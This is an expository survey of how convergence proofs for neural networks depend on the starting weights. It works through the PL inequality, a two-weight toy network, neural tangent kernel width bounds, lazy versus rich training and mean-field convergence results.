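# Small-initialisation and bounded-perturbation conditions in convergence proofs for neural networks

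## What must a convergence proof show, and why does it depend on the starting weights?

A neural network is a function that combines many simple arithmetic units, called neurons. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means choosing weights that make the network's outputs match a set of examples. Nearly all training uses some version of gradient descent, which starts from random weights, measures how wrong the outputs are, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and repeats. This works very well in practice, but it is harder to prove that it must work, because the error has flat places that are not its lowest points, and training might stop at one of them.

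A convergence proof rules this out for some class of networks and data. Almost every such proof assumes something about the starting weights, for example that they are very close to zero, that training never moves them far, or that their size shrinks at a set rate as the network grows.

The standard object of study is the two-layer network. It takes an input x, passes it through m hidden neurons and adds up the results:

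f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x).

Here each wⱼ is a vector of incoming weights, each aⱼ is a single outgoing weight, m is the width, and σ is a fixed activation function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Write θ for all the weights together. Given n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the training loss is the average squared error,

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

and gradient descent repeats the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count the random start as part of the learning rule, on the same footing as the update. That is a sensible way to look at it, since the update alone does not determine where training ends.

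Theorists often let the step size go to zero, so that the weights follow a continuous path called gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). The chain rule then gives dL/dt = −‖∇L‖², so the loss can never rise. The proof must still show that the gradient does not approach zero while the loss is large.

### Smoothness and the PL inequality

With steps of finite size, a proof usually has two ingredients. One is smoothness, which means that for some constant β, moving the weights by a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr. A gradient descent step of size 1/β then lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2β). Without such a bound, a step could overshoot and increase the loss.

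The second ingredient is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, which Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz published independently in 1963. It requires a constant μ > 0 with

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ(L(θ) − L*),

where L* is the lowest possible loss. As long as the loss is above its minimum, the gradient has at least a certain size. Putting the two together takes about three lines, as Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, showed: each step multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − μ/β. The excess therefore shrinks exponentially. For gradient flow the corresponding bound is e^(−2μt).

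The theorem does not require the loss to be convex, that is, bowl-shaped. Karimi and colleagues give the wavy function x² + 3sin²x as an example, with μ = 1/32. Its second derivative never exceeds 8, so the theorem guarantees that each step multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − 1/256, which halves it in about 177 steps. This rate is slow, and it can be far worse for other functions. In their ten-year retrospective, *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) recall Francis Bach's early objection that μ may be so small that the exponential rate is useless for any reasonable number of steps.

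### Why neither ingredient holds everywhere

Wang (2026) points out in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* that neural network losses generally satisfy neither condition over the whole space of weights.

Smoothness fails because layers multiply one another. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weight by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, consider a perfect solution in which one layer has size ε and the other 1/ε. A small change to the small layer then changes its gradient by about 1/ε² times as much. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no single β holds for all weights.

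The PL inequality fails most clearly where every weight is zero. The derivative of the output with respect to aⱼ is σ(wⱼ·x), which is zero because wⱼ is zero. The derivative with respect to wⱼ has a factor of aⱼ, which is also zero. The gradient therefore vanishes, so the PL inequality would require the loss to be minimal there. But the network outputs 0 for every example, and the loss from doing so is not minimal.

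This point is normally a saddle, meaning that the loss falls in some directions away from it and rises in others. If a hidden neuron has very small weights and its output correlates with the labels, one sign of aⱼ moves the network's output slightly towards the labels and lowers the loss, while the other sign raises it. Both changes are proportional to the product of two small weights, so they do not appear to first order in the gradient.

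However, these conditions need not hold globally. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, show that the PL inequality need only hold in a ball around the starting weights, provided the radius is large enough, of order 1/μ. The ball then contains weights that fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent reaches them. For squared error, the local constant is the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products between the network's parameter gradients at pairs of inputs. So β and μ matter only at the weights that training visits, which depend on the starting weights.

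### A network with two weights

A very small case shows nearly all of this. Take one input, one neuron and no activation function, so that the network multiplies its input by v and then by u. Ask it to send 1 to 1. The loss is

L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)².

Its partial derivatives are (uv − 1)v and (uv − 1)u. Squaring and adding gives

‖∇L‖² = (uv − 1)²(u² + v²) = 2(u² + v²)L.

This is the PL inequality, holding with equality, but with a μ = u² + v² that changes with the weights. It is large far from the origin and zero at the origin, which is a saddle point where the loss curves downwards along u = v and upwards along u = −v. The curvature in the v direction is u², which has no upper limit, so smoothness fails as well.

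Gradient flow also has a conserved quantity here. Since du/dt = (1 − uv)v and dv/dt = (1 − uv)u,

d(u² − v²)/dt = 2uv(1 − uv) − 2uv(1 − uv) = 0.

Du and colleagues proved more generally that in networks with linear or ReLU activations, gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared size of each hidden neuron's incoming weights and that of its outgoing weights. When the difference is zero, the layers are balanced and stay balanced. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) explains that in the two-weight case, the conserved value also determines which pair with uv = 1 is the end point. Gradient descent with finite steps preserves the difference only approximately. In the two-weight case, one step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²(1 − uv)², which is close to 1 when η is small.

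If u and v both start at ε, they stay equal, and their product p = uv follows the logistic equation dp/dt = 2p(1 − p). The product reaches ½ at time ½ ln((1 − ε²)/ε²), which is very nearly ln(1/ε) for small ε.

| Start (u, v) | u² − v² | End point | Distance from start to end | Time to reach uv = ½ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1.40 | 4.6 |
| (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 13.8 |
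| (0.01, −0.01) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.014 | never |
| (10, 0) | 100 | about (10.0005, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.007 |

Making the starting weights ten thousand times smaller only triples the training time, but the sign of one weight determines whether training succeeds. From (0.01, −0.01), the weights converge to the saddle and the loss stays at ½.

A random start never lands exactly on the line u = −v. More generally, *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (Moon, 2026) notes that, under suitable regularity conditions, the starts from which gradient descent converges to an unstable stationary point have measure zero. But this gives no bound on the escape time. From (0.01, −0.00999) the flow does escape, but at a time of about 12.2 instead of 4.6. The escape time depends on the sum u + v, which grows while the difference u − v shrinks, so the pair first turns towards the direction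 u = v and only then becomes large. In larger networks, researchers call this early turning the alignment phase.

Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, used this same example to ask which starts guarantee an exponential rate. They rewrote the instantaneous rate 2(u² + v²) as

2√((u² − v²)² + 4(uv)²).

The rate stays away from zero for two kinds of starting weights. In the first, u² − v² is not zero, and because training conserves this quantity, the rate always stays above 2|u² − v²|. In the second, the product uv starts between 0 and 2, so it can only move closer to 1. The starting weights (0.01, −0.01) meet neither condition.

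From (10, 0), the guaranteed rate is 200, almost exactly the true rate. From (0.01, 0.01), it is 0.0004. Using only that rate, one would predict that uv takes about 3,500 time units to reach ½, when it actually takes 4.6. The guarantee is correct but far too pessimistic, because it applies the slowest rate to all of training. A proof that begins near zero therefore can't usefully rely on a single PL constant and has to follow the weights through the stages of training.

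Large starts have a cost of their own once steps are finite. For this loss Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, found the exact largest step size that permits convergence from almost any start. With target 1 and s = u² + v² it is the smaller of 1 and

8 / (s + √(s² − 16(uv − 1))).

Near zero, the step-size limit is 1. At (10, 0) it is about 0.04, because the surface is much steeper there. The lower limit need not make training slow. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent moves from (10, 0) to (10, 0.1) in a single step, where the product is exactly 1.

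### The kinds of condition

The starts in the table correspond to assumptions that recur throughout the literature.

A small-initialisation condition puts the starting weights below a stated threshold ε, and often the theorem describes only the limit as ε goes to zero. Starting small makes the path of the weights predictable. Suppose u = 0.01 and v = 0.012, a mismatch of 20 per cent. The conserved difference u² − v² is then only 0.000044 in absolute value, and when the weights reach the target they differ by about 0.002 per cent, so the initial mismatch has almost disappeared. However, a small start does not determine the sign of u + v or prevent a bad draw near the line u = −v.

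A bounded-movement condition keeps the weights within some distance of their starting values. Anywhere within distance 1 of (10, 0), u is at least 9, so the loss falls at a rate of at least 162 whatever the value of v. Simon and colleagues use the established terms "lazy" for training in which the weights hardly move and the network acts like its linear approximation around the start, and "rich" for training in which the weights move enough to change the network's internal features. Training from (10, 0) is lazy, whereas the weights have to grow a hundredfold when training starts from (0.01, 0.01).

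Closeness to an ideal pattern is a different requirement from bounded movement, although theorems may state both as a small allowed distance. Here the distance is measured from a special arrangement in which the equations simplify. In the example, this is the line u = v, on which two equations become one. For larger networks, it may be exactly balanced layers, or data whose inputs are all at right angles to one another. The proof solves the ideal case and then shows that a small departure from it stays small for long enough. Closeness and bounded movement are both bounded-perturbation conditions, but a network can satisfy either without the other. For example, weights that start at (10, 0) hardly move but are far from balanced.

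Finally, the effect of the starting weights depends on the size of the network. If the single pair is replaced by m pairs, so that the output is u₁v₁ + … + uₘvₘ, and every weight is drawn at random with standard deviation 0.1, the PL constant is the sum of all the squared weights, about 0.02m. With one pair, this is a start near zero. With 5,000 pairs, the constant is about 100, the same as at (10, 0), though the individual weights are no larger. Depth also affects the training time. If the network multiplies three weights instead of two, all starting at 0.01, the time to reach ½ is about 99 rather than 4.6, and from 10⁻⁶ it is about a million. A threshold on the weights is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it varies with the size of the network.

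### How practitioners set the starting weights

Two initialisation rules serve as the benchmark. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, introduced what is now called the Xavier rule. In its simplest form, it draws each weight with mean zero and variance 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron. The usual software version replaces n with the average of the layer's input and output counts, which gives a variance of 2/(n_in + n_out). He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, adapted the rule to ReLU networks. A neuron adds up n products, so the variance of its sum is n times the variance of a weight times the mean square of an input. The ReLU sets the negative half of the previous layer's sums to zero, which halves that mean square. The weights therefore need variance 2/n, or standard deviation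 √(2/n), to keep the signal the same size from layer to layer.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs, this gives a typical weight of 0.045 under the He rule and 0.032 under the simple Xavier rule. Although each weight is small, the squared length of a neuron's whole incoming weight vector is about 2 under the He rule and about 1 under the Xavier rule, however many inputs it has. A standard start is therefore not close to zero by the measure that matters in the two-weight example.

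He and colleagues also had a practical reason not to use smaller initial weights. They calculated that, in a network with ten convolutional layers, drawing the weights with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 would make the gradient passed back from the tenth layer to the second about 17,000 times smaller than under their rule. A 30-layer network trained under their rule but stalled completely under the Xavier rule, which makes the initial weights smaller by a factor of only √2 per layer.

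## How does staying near the starting weights force the loss to zero?

To apply the local PL inequality to an actual network, a proof must show that the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel stays bounded away from zero within a large enough ball around the starting weights. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Póczos and colleagues, 2018) did this for wide two-layer ReLU networks. Its proof uses only linear algebra and elementary probability, and many later proofs follow the same pattern.

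The setup is the standard two-layer network with its output multiplied by 1/√m, where m is the network's width. This factor keeps the starting output at about the same size at any width, as the Xavier rule does. Each incoming weight vector wᵣ is initially drawn from a standard Gaussian, and each outgoing weight aᵣ is randomly set to +1 or −1. In the basic version, training changes only the incoming weights. Inputs have length 1 and labels are bounded. The loss here is half the sum of the squared errors, without dividing by the number of training examples n.

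### The kernel matrix and its smallest eigenvalue

The proof follows the predictions instead of the weights. Let u be the list of the network's n outputs on the training inputs and y the list of labels. Under gradient flow the chain rule gives

du/dt = H(y − u),

where H is the neural tangent kernel, an n × n matrix. Changing wᵣ affects the output on xᵢ only if neuron r is active there, meaning that wᵣ·xᵢ is not negative. Its entries are therefore simple:

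Hᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ) × (the fraction of neurons active on both xᵢ and xⱼ).

At the start, this fraction is an average over m random neurons, so for large m it is close to a probability. H is then close to a fixed matrix H^∞ that depends only on the inputs. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the entries of H^∞ as xᵢ·xⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ))/2π. Its smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is the slowest rate at which any pattern of errors shrinks.

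With only two inputs, λ₀ depends on the angle between them. The diagonal entries of H^∞ are always ½, and the off-diagonal entries are zero when the inputs are at right angles, so λ₀ is then ½. It falls to ⅓ at 60 degrees, 0.035 at 10 degrees and 0.0029 at one degree. When two inputs point almost the same way, the network can hardly raise its output on one without raising it on the other, so it is slow to fit different labels to them. Du and colleagues proved that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

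### From a small ball to zero loss

At the start, H differs from H^∞ only by sampling error. A width of order (n²/λ₀²) log(n/δ) keeps the difference to at most λ₀/4 with probability 1 − δ, so the smallest eigenvalue of H starts at ¾λ₀ or more.

Now suppose that every neuron stays within some distance R of where it started. H can change only if neurons switch between active and inactive on some input. Since inputs have length 1, neuron r can switch on xᵢ only if wᵣ·xᵢ started between −R and R. That starting value is a standard Gaussian, so the probability is at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. Summing the possible changes over all n² entries, the proof finds that with

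R = cδλ₀/n²

for a small constant c, H moves by less than another λ₀/4. Its smallest eigenvalue therefore stays above λ₀/2 everywhere in the ball.

While that holds, the loss falls exponentially, because

d‖y − u‖²/dt = −2(y − u)ᵀH(y − u) ≤ −λ₀‖y − u‖².

The speed of each neuron is at most √(n/m) ‖y − u‖. As the error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2), adding up the speed over all time gives a finite distance,

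R′ = 2√n ‖y − u(0)‖ / (√m λ₀).

(The paper omits the 2 from R′ for gradient flow, which does not affect the order of the result.) The width m appears in the denominator of R′. With more neurons, each one needs to contribute less to the correction, so each moves less. A large enough m brings R′ below R.

The proof must show both that the weights stay in the ball and that the loss falls, and each claim depends on the other. It avoids circularity by using contradiction. Suppose some neuron reaches distance R from its starting weights, and let t* be the first time any neuron does. Until t*, every neuron is inside its ball, so the eigenvalue is above λ₀/2 and the loss falls exponentially. Then no neuron can have travelled farther than R′ by t*. Since R′ is less than R, this contradicts the definition of t*, so no neuron ever reaches distance R. The width condition ensures that R′ is strictly smaller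 than R. In the two-weight example at (10, 0), there was such a margin because training covered only a tenth of the distance known to be safe.

For finite steps, the proof uses induction instead of the first exit time. If the loss bound has held up to step k, the weights after the next step are still within the allowed distance, which gives the loss bound at step k + 1. The step size must be at most of order λ₀/n², because a larger step could overshoot. Du and colleagues also extended the gradient-flow result to training both layers, though the required width gains a logarithmic factor.

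### What the width bound requires

Setting R′ < R and solving for m gives the bound as they print it:

m = Ω(n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³)),

where Ω means "at least a constant times" and δ is the permitted probability of failure.

With 1,000 examples, n⁶ is 10¹⁸. Since the diagonal of H^∞ is ½, λ₀ can never exceed ½, so 1/λ₀⁴ is at least 16. The formula therefore requires at least 1.6 × 10¹⁹ neurons, even for inputs exactly at right angles to one another. Allowing a 10 per cent chance of failure multiplies this by 1,000, and the hidden constant, worked out from the inequalities above, multiplies it by a further hundred or more. If just two of the thousand inputs are one degree apart, λ₀ is at most 0.0029, and the requirement is at least about 1.5 × 10²⁸ neurons before including δ and the constant.

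Much of this comes from crude counting. R is proportional to 1/n² because the proof adds up the worst changes in all n² entries of the matrix, and squaring R contributes n⁴. The remaining n² comes from the bound on each neuron's speed and from the size of the starting error. Du and colleagues wrote that they had chosen the simplest probability inequalities to keep the proof clean and expected sharper ones to help. They also trained networks on 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, necessarily at widths far smaller than the proof requires. Wider networks converged faster, fewer of their neurons switched, and the largest distance any neuron moved was smaller, as the proof predicts.

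### How the bound came down

Extending the proofs from two layers to many at first made the bound worse, because a ReLU that switches on or off in an early layer changes the input to every later one. In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) proved convergence for ReLU networks of any depth L, initialised with the He rule's variance. They trained the hidden layers and covered squared error and several other losses. Instead of λ₀, they assumed a minimum distance φ between any two inputs. They give the required width only as an unspecified polynomial. They concede that it is "quite large" and attribute this mostly to a worst-case treatment of the kink in the ReLU. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, give its order as n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸, in which n²⁴ alone is 10⁷² for 1,000 examples.

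*Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2018) appeared at almost the same time and treated two-class problems with a broad family of losses, again from a Gaussian start. It made the milder assumption that there is a gap between inputs with different labels. For some losses, however, the width must grow as the target error shrinks. Zou and Gu then reduced the bound on the width needed for squared error to n⁸L¹²/φ⁴, using a better lower bound on the gradient and a tighter estimate of how far the weights move.

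The exponent of 8 is larger than the 6 in the two-layer proof, but the two-layer bound also depends on n through λ₀. Zou and Gu show that λ₀ is at least of order φ/n², which turns n⁶/λ₀⁴ into n¹⁴/φ⁴. *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets* (2019) uses a different estimate of the eigenvalue and gets about n⁶/φ⁶ from the same theorem, ignoring logarithms. Comparing powers of n between papers is therefore not very informative unless the papers make the same assumption about the data.

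Smooth activation functions greatly reduce the width required for the proof, because there are no neurons switching on or off to count. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, studied two-layer networks with squared error, training only the first layer and making half the outgoing weights positive and half negative. For typical data with d input dimensions, their proof requires the number of trained weights, md, to be of order n² for smooth activations and n⁴/d² for ReLU. With 1,000 examples in 32 dimensions, and ignoring constants, that is about 31,000 neurons for smooth activations and 30 million for ReLU. Their experiments suggested that a constant multiple of n trained weights is enough in practice.

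Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021), in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, lowered the number of weights needed in the smooth case to about n^1.5, which is roughly 1,000 neurons in the same example. They train both layers from a family of Gaussian starts that includes the He rule, so their setup is much closer to practice. Two of their assumptions weaken the result. They assume that the output layer's largest singular value stays bounded throughout training, which a convergence proof would ideally derive. They also scale the labels so that the vector of n labels has length at most 1, which makes the starting error smaller.

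Classification proofs can also reduce the required width by making an assumption about the labels. Squared-error proofs require every pattern of errors to shrink, including patterns that arise only with random labels. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) instead assumes that the limiting kernel's features separate the actual labels by a margin γ. The width of a two-layer ReLU network then needs to grow only with powers of log n, although it rises steeply as γ shrinks. For the logistic loss, *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues, 2022) gives the required width as γ⁻⁸ log n and reduces it to γ⁻² log n. With γ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, these are about 700 million and 700 neurons, before constants. The guarantee is weaker than for squared error because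 the loss falls roughly as 1/t after t steps instead of exponentially.

*How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (2019) extended the margin approach to deep networks. In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) give its width bound as order L²²/γ⁸ and reduce it to L¹⁶/γ⁸. For ten layers and a margin of 0.1, this is still 10²⁴ neurons per layer. One reason they give for using a margin is that λ₀ tends to zero as the training set grows. In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) also avoid λ₀, for squared error, with a width polynomial in L, n and d. These two later papers mainly concern error on new data, and the theorem of Zhou and colleagues does not guarantee zero training loss.

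| Work | Network and layers trained | Loss | Start | Sufficient width, without constants and logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Du and colleagues | two-layer ReLU; first, or both | squared | Gaussian, random output signs | n⁶/λ₀⁴ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | deep ReLU; hidden | squared and others | He variance | n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸ |
| Zou and colleagues | deep ReLU; all but output | classification losses | He variance, half the outputs of each sign | polynomial in n, L, 1/φ; for some losses also 1/error |
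| Zou and Gu | deep ReLU; all but output | squared | He variance | n⁸L¹²/φ⁴ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | two-layer; first | squared | Gaussian, half the outputs of each sign | n²/d smooth, n⁴/d³ ReLU |
| Ji and Telgarsky | two-layer ReLU; first | logistic | Gaussian | γ⁻⁸ |
| Song and colleagues | two-layer smooth; both | squared | Gaussian, including He | n^1.5/d |
| Munteanu and colleagues | two-layer ReLU; first | squared; logistic | paired, zero output | n²/λ₀²; γ⁻² |
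| Li and colleagues | deep ReLU; all but output | logistic | paired, zero output | L¹⁶/γ⁸ |
| Zhou and colleagues | deep ReLU; all but output | squared (test error) | paired, zero output | polynomial in L, n, d |

A recent test suggests that the mechanism works at far smaller widths than the theorems cover. Lyu (2026), in *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs*, uses the same argument to prove convergence for two-layer networks that learn to satisfy differential equations. The theorem's sufficient width is more than twelve orders of magnitude above the widths in the experiments. Yet in 770 training runs, every network wider than 16 neurons kept at least half of its reference eigenvalue at every checkpoint, and the loss fell in every run. The results come from small, controlled problems, so they don't establish what happens in large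 networks, but they suggest that the gap between the theorem and the experiments is largely due to loose estimates in the proof.

### Why many proofs start from zero output

Several of these proofs initialise the network to output exactly zero before training. Munteanu and colleagues draw the neurons in pairs that share the same incoming weights but have outgoing weights of +1 and −1, so their contributions cancel on every input. If the incoming weights were instead drawn independently, with half the neurons given each sign, the output would be zero only on average.

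The two neurons in each pair receive opposite gradients and begin to separate at the first step, so the pairing does not cancel the gradient. In the kernel H, each neuron's sign is multiplied by itself, so the minus signs disappear and H is the same as for a network with half as many independent neurons.

Pairing the neurons helps because it fixes the starting error ‖y − u(0)‖, which sets how far the weights may have to move. With independent neurons the starting output is random, and Du and colleagues must allow for an unlucky draw, which adds one of their three factors of 1/δ. With pairs the starting error is the size of the labels. Pairing also lets Munteanu and colleagues drop the factor 1/√m that kept the network's starting output small, and choose the step size without balancing it against that output. These changes reduce the width needed for squared error to n²/λ₀², from n⁴/λ₀⁴ in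 an earlier proof by Zhao Song and Xin Yang. For 1,000 examples at right angles, the new formula gives 4 million neurons, compared with 1.6 × 10¹⁹ from Du and colleagues' formula, again before constants.

In other proofs the pairing is only a convenience. Li and colleagues write that general initialisations would not affect their main results, and Zhou and colleagues write that one can drop the pairing by tracking an additional error term. The pairing matters more in the theory of lazy training.

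### When is training lazy?

The proof above shows that H does not change much. If H did not change at all, the network would be exactly linear in its weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2019), asked what makes the training of a model h(w) from starting weights w₀ lazy. They compare two effects of one small gradient step, the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the model's derivative. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially before the derivative has had time to change. For squared error with target y, this holds when

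κ = ‖h(w₀) − y‖ × ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here Dh is the first derivative of the model with respect to its weights and D²h is the second. So κ is the error still to be removed, times the curvature of the model, divided by the square of its slope.

In the two-weight network h = uv with target 1, the second derivative has size 1 and the squared slope is u² + v², so κ = |uv − 1|/(u² + v²). At (10, 0), κ is 0.01, and at (0.01, 0.01) it is about 5,000. These values agree with the earlier description of training as lazy from the first start and rich from the second.

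Much of the paper is about the fact that the definition of κ does not include width. If a smooth model's starting output is zero, multiplying the model by a constant α leaves its initial error unchanged and shrinks κ in proportion to 1/α. Chizat and colleagues prove that over any fixed training time the weights then move a distance of order 1/α, while the true and linearised paths differ by only order 1/α². If the linearised model can also fit every possible set of outputs, and the loss is strongly convex in those outputs, a large enough α guarantees exponential convergence to zero loss. This fails if the starting output is not zero, because multiplying the model by α would also multiply its initial error.

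For models like uv, making the starting weights larger has the same effect as raising α. For example, starting at (10, 0) instead of (1, 0) is equivalent to multiplying the output by 100. Wide two-layer networks with the factor 1/√m also become lazy, with κ falling as 1/√m on average, though this depends on how the output scales with width. Chizat and colleagues see a drawback to this easy convergence, because a lazy network is in effect a linear method.

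However, a convergence proof around the starting weights does not by itself show that training is lazy. Song and colleagues bound the distance between the true and linearised training paths for their own networks. Their bound goes to zero when the outgoing weights start much smaller than the incoming ones, and becomes infinite in the opposite case. Because it is only an upper bound, it allows for rich training but can't prove that it ever happens.

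### Why the kernel hardly changes in wide networks

Many papers explain the stable kernel by saying that the weights of a wide network hardly move. Liu, Zhu and Belkin, who also proved the local PL result, dispute this in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020), arguing that it depends on how one measures movement. Each weight changes by order 1/√m, which vanishes as the network grows. But there are m such changes, and the Euclidean distance between the starting and final weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, does not shrink.

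The total distance the weights travel cannot shrink as the network gets wider. To correct an error, the weights must travel at least the size of the error divided by the steepest slope of the output. At (10, 0) in the two-weight example, the slope is about 10 and the distance was 0.1. In a wide network with the factor 1/√m, the slope stays of order 1 at any width, so the distance does too. The bound from the ReLU proof is consistent with this. If each of m neurons moves at most R′, the total distance is at most √m R′ = 2√n ‖y − u(0)‖/λ₀, which does not contain m.

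What does shrink is the second derivative of the network's output, known as the Hessian. For a two-layer network with a smooth activation, one input dimension and fixed outgoing weights, the calculation takes a few lines. No two incoming weights interact, so the Hessian is diagonal, with entries

aᵣσ″(wᵣx)x²/√m.

The size of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry, which here is of order 1/√m, so the slope can change only by order 1/√m over a ball of any fixed radius. The squared slope is a sum of m terms of order 1/m, so it stays of order 1. The kernel can therefore also change only by order 1/√m. Liu and colleagues show that the same scaling holds for deep networks if the output layer is linear and no layer is narrow.

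This objection applies more to an explanation than to the criterion κ, which includes both the error and the curvature. Multiplying a model by a large α is equivalent to dividing the labels by α, which leaves the model very little to learn. In wide networks with ordinary labels and ordinary random initialisation, the error is of order 1, and κ is small because the curvature is small. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Chizat and colleagues treated two-layer networks with a separate argument that does not rely on rescaling.

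The small movement of individual neurons also matters. A ReLU has no useful second derivative, and in the proof by Du and colleagues the kernel is stable because each neuron moves so little that few of them switch on or off. This works only because the kernel is an average over neurons, so a few switches hardly change it.

If the network passes its final output f through a nonlinear function g, the kernel changes during training however little each weight moves. The chain rule multiplies each kernel entry by g′(f(xᵢ))g′(f(xⱼ)), and these factors change because f changes by an amount of order 1. Liu and colleagues prove that the Hessian of such networks does not vanish as width grows, but they also construct examples that gradient descent trains to zero loss. Convergence needs the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to stay away from zero, which it can do even if the kernel changes a good deal.

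## How do the conditions change with width, input dimension and depth?

The kernel proof multiplied the two-layer network's output by 1/√m, where m is the width. To see what this factor does, replace it with a general power of m:

f(x) = m^(−b) (a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)),

where every weight starts at order 1. Training has to change the output by about 1, the size of the labels. If each neuron's weights change by δ in a helpful direction, the output changes by about m × m^(−b) × δ. So δ must be about m^(b−1).

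With b = ½, δ is about 1/√m, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. It vanishes as the network grows, so training is lazy. With b = 1, δ is about 1 at any width. The neurons must move about as far as their starting size, which changes the features, so training is rich. The criterion κ of Chizat, Oyallon and Bach scales the same way as δ. For an error of order 1, κ is of order m^(b−1), because the curvature is of order m^(−b) and the squared slope is of order m^(1−2b).

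By this count, any b below 1 gives lazy training in the limit. Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit*, proved a version of this for b between ½ and 1 under Newton's method, which uses second derivatives as well as the gradient. As the network widens, the update to each weight goes to zero and the network behaves like its linear approximation.

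The power b also affects the starting output. A sum of m terms with random signs has size about √m, so the output starts at order 1 when b = ½ and at order 1/√m when b = 1. A wide network with the factor 1/m therefore starts with almost zero output, although none of its weights is small. The gradient for each neuron is also of order 1/m, so theorists usually multiply the step size by m to compensate.

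### Convergence when the neurons move

With the factor 1/m, the kernel changes during training, so a proof can no longer rely on its initial value. But the output is now an average over neurons, so it depends only on the distribution of their weights. As m goes to infinity, this distribution follows its own equation, called the mean-field limit. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) derives the equation for stochastic gradient descent, which uses one training example at a time.

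The output is linear in the distribution, so the squared error is convex in it. Gradient descent can still fail, because it can't remove a neuron from one place and recreate it in another. As Mei and colleagues point out, each neuron has to move continuously and may get stuck on the way.

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, showed that a suitable start rules out bad end points. Their argument is by contradiction. Suppose the flow converges to a distribution that is not a global minimum. By convexity, there is some kind of neuron of which the network has too little, meaning that adding more would lower the loss. Neurons of that kind keep growing. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, call a set of such neurons an escape region, and for a neuron in it with outgoing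 weight a they show that

d(a²/2)/dt ≥ η

for some fixed η > 0. If a fraction q of the neurons lies in the region, the average of a² over the network is at least 2ηqt after a further time t. This grows without limit, which is impossible if the distribution converges in the sense the theorem assumes.

The argument needs q to be positive. The location of the escape region is not known in advance, so the initialisation must place neurons everywhere. For a modified form of ReLU network, Chizat and Bach spread the initial neurons over a whole sphere of any positive radius. The condition therefore concerns the variety of the initial neurons rather than their size. No finite network meets it exactly, and the theorem gives no sufficient width.

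The result also applies only if the flow converges, in which case its limit is a global minimum. Chizat and Bach did not expect the flow to keep moving forever, but could not rule this out under useful assumptions. The theorem also gives no convergence rate. In a small experiment with labels from a four-neuron ReLU network, training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100. So on easy problems, a few spare neurons may be enough, even though the theorem assumes infinitely many.

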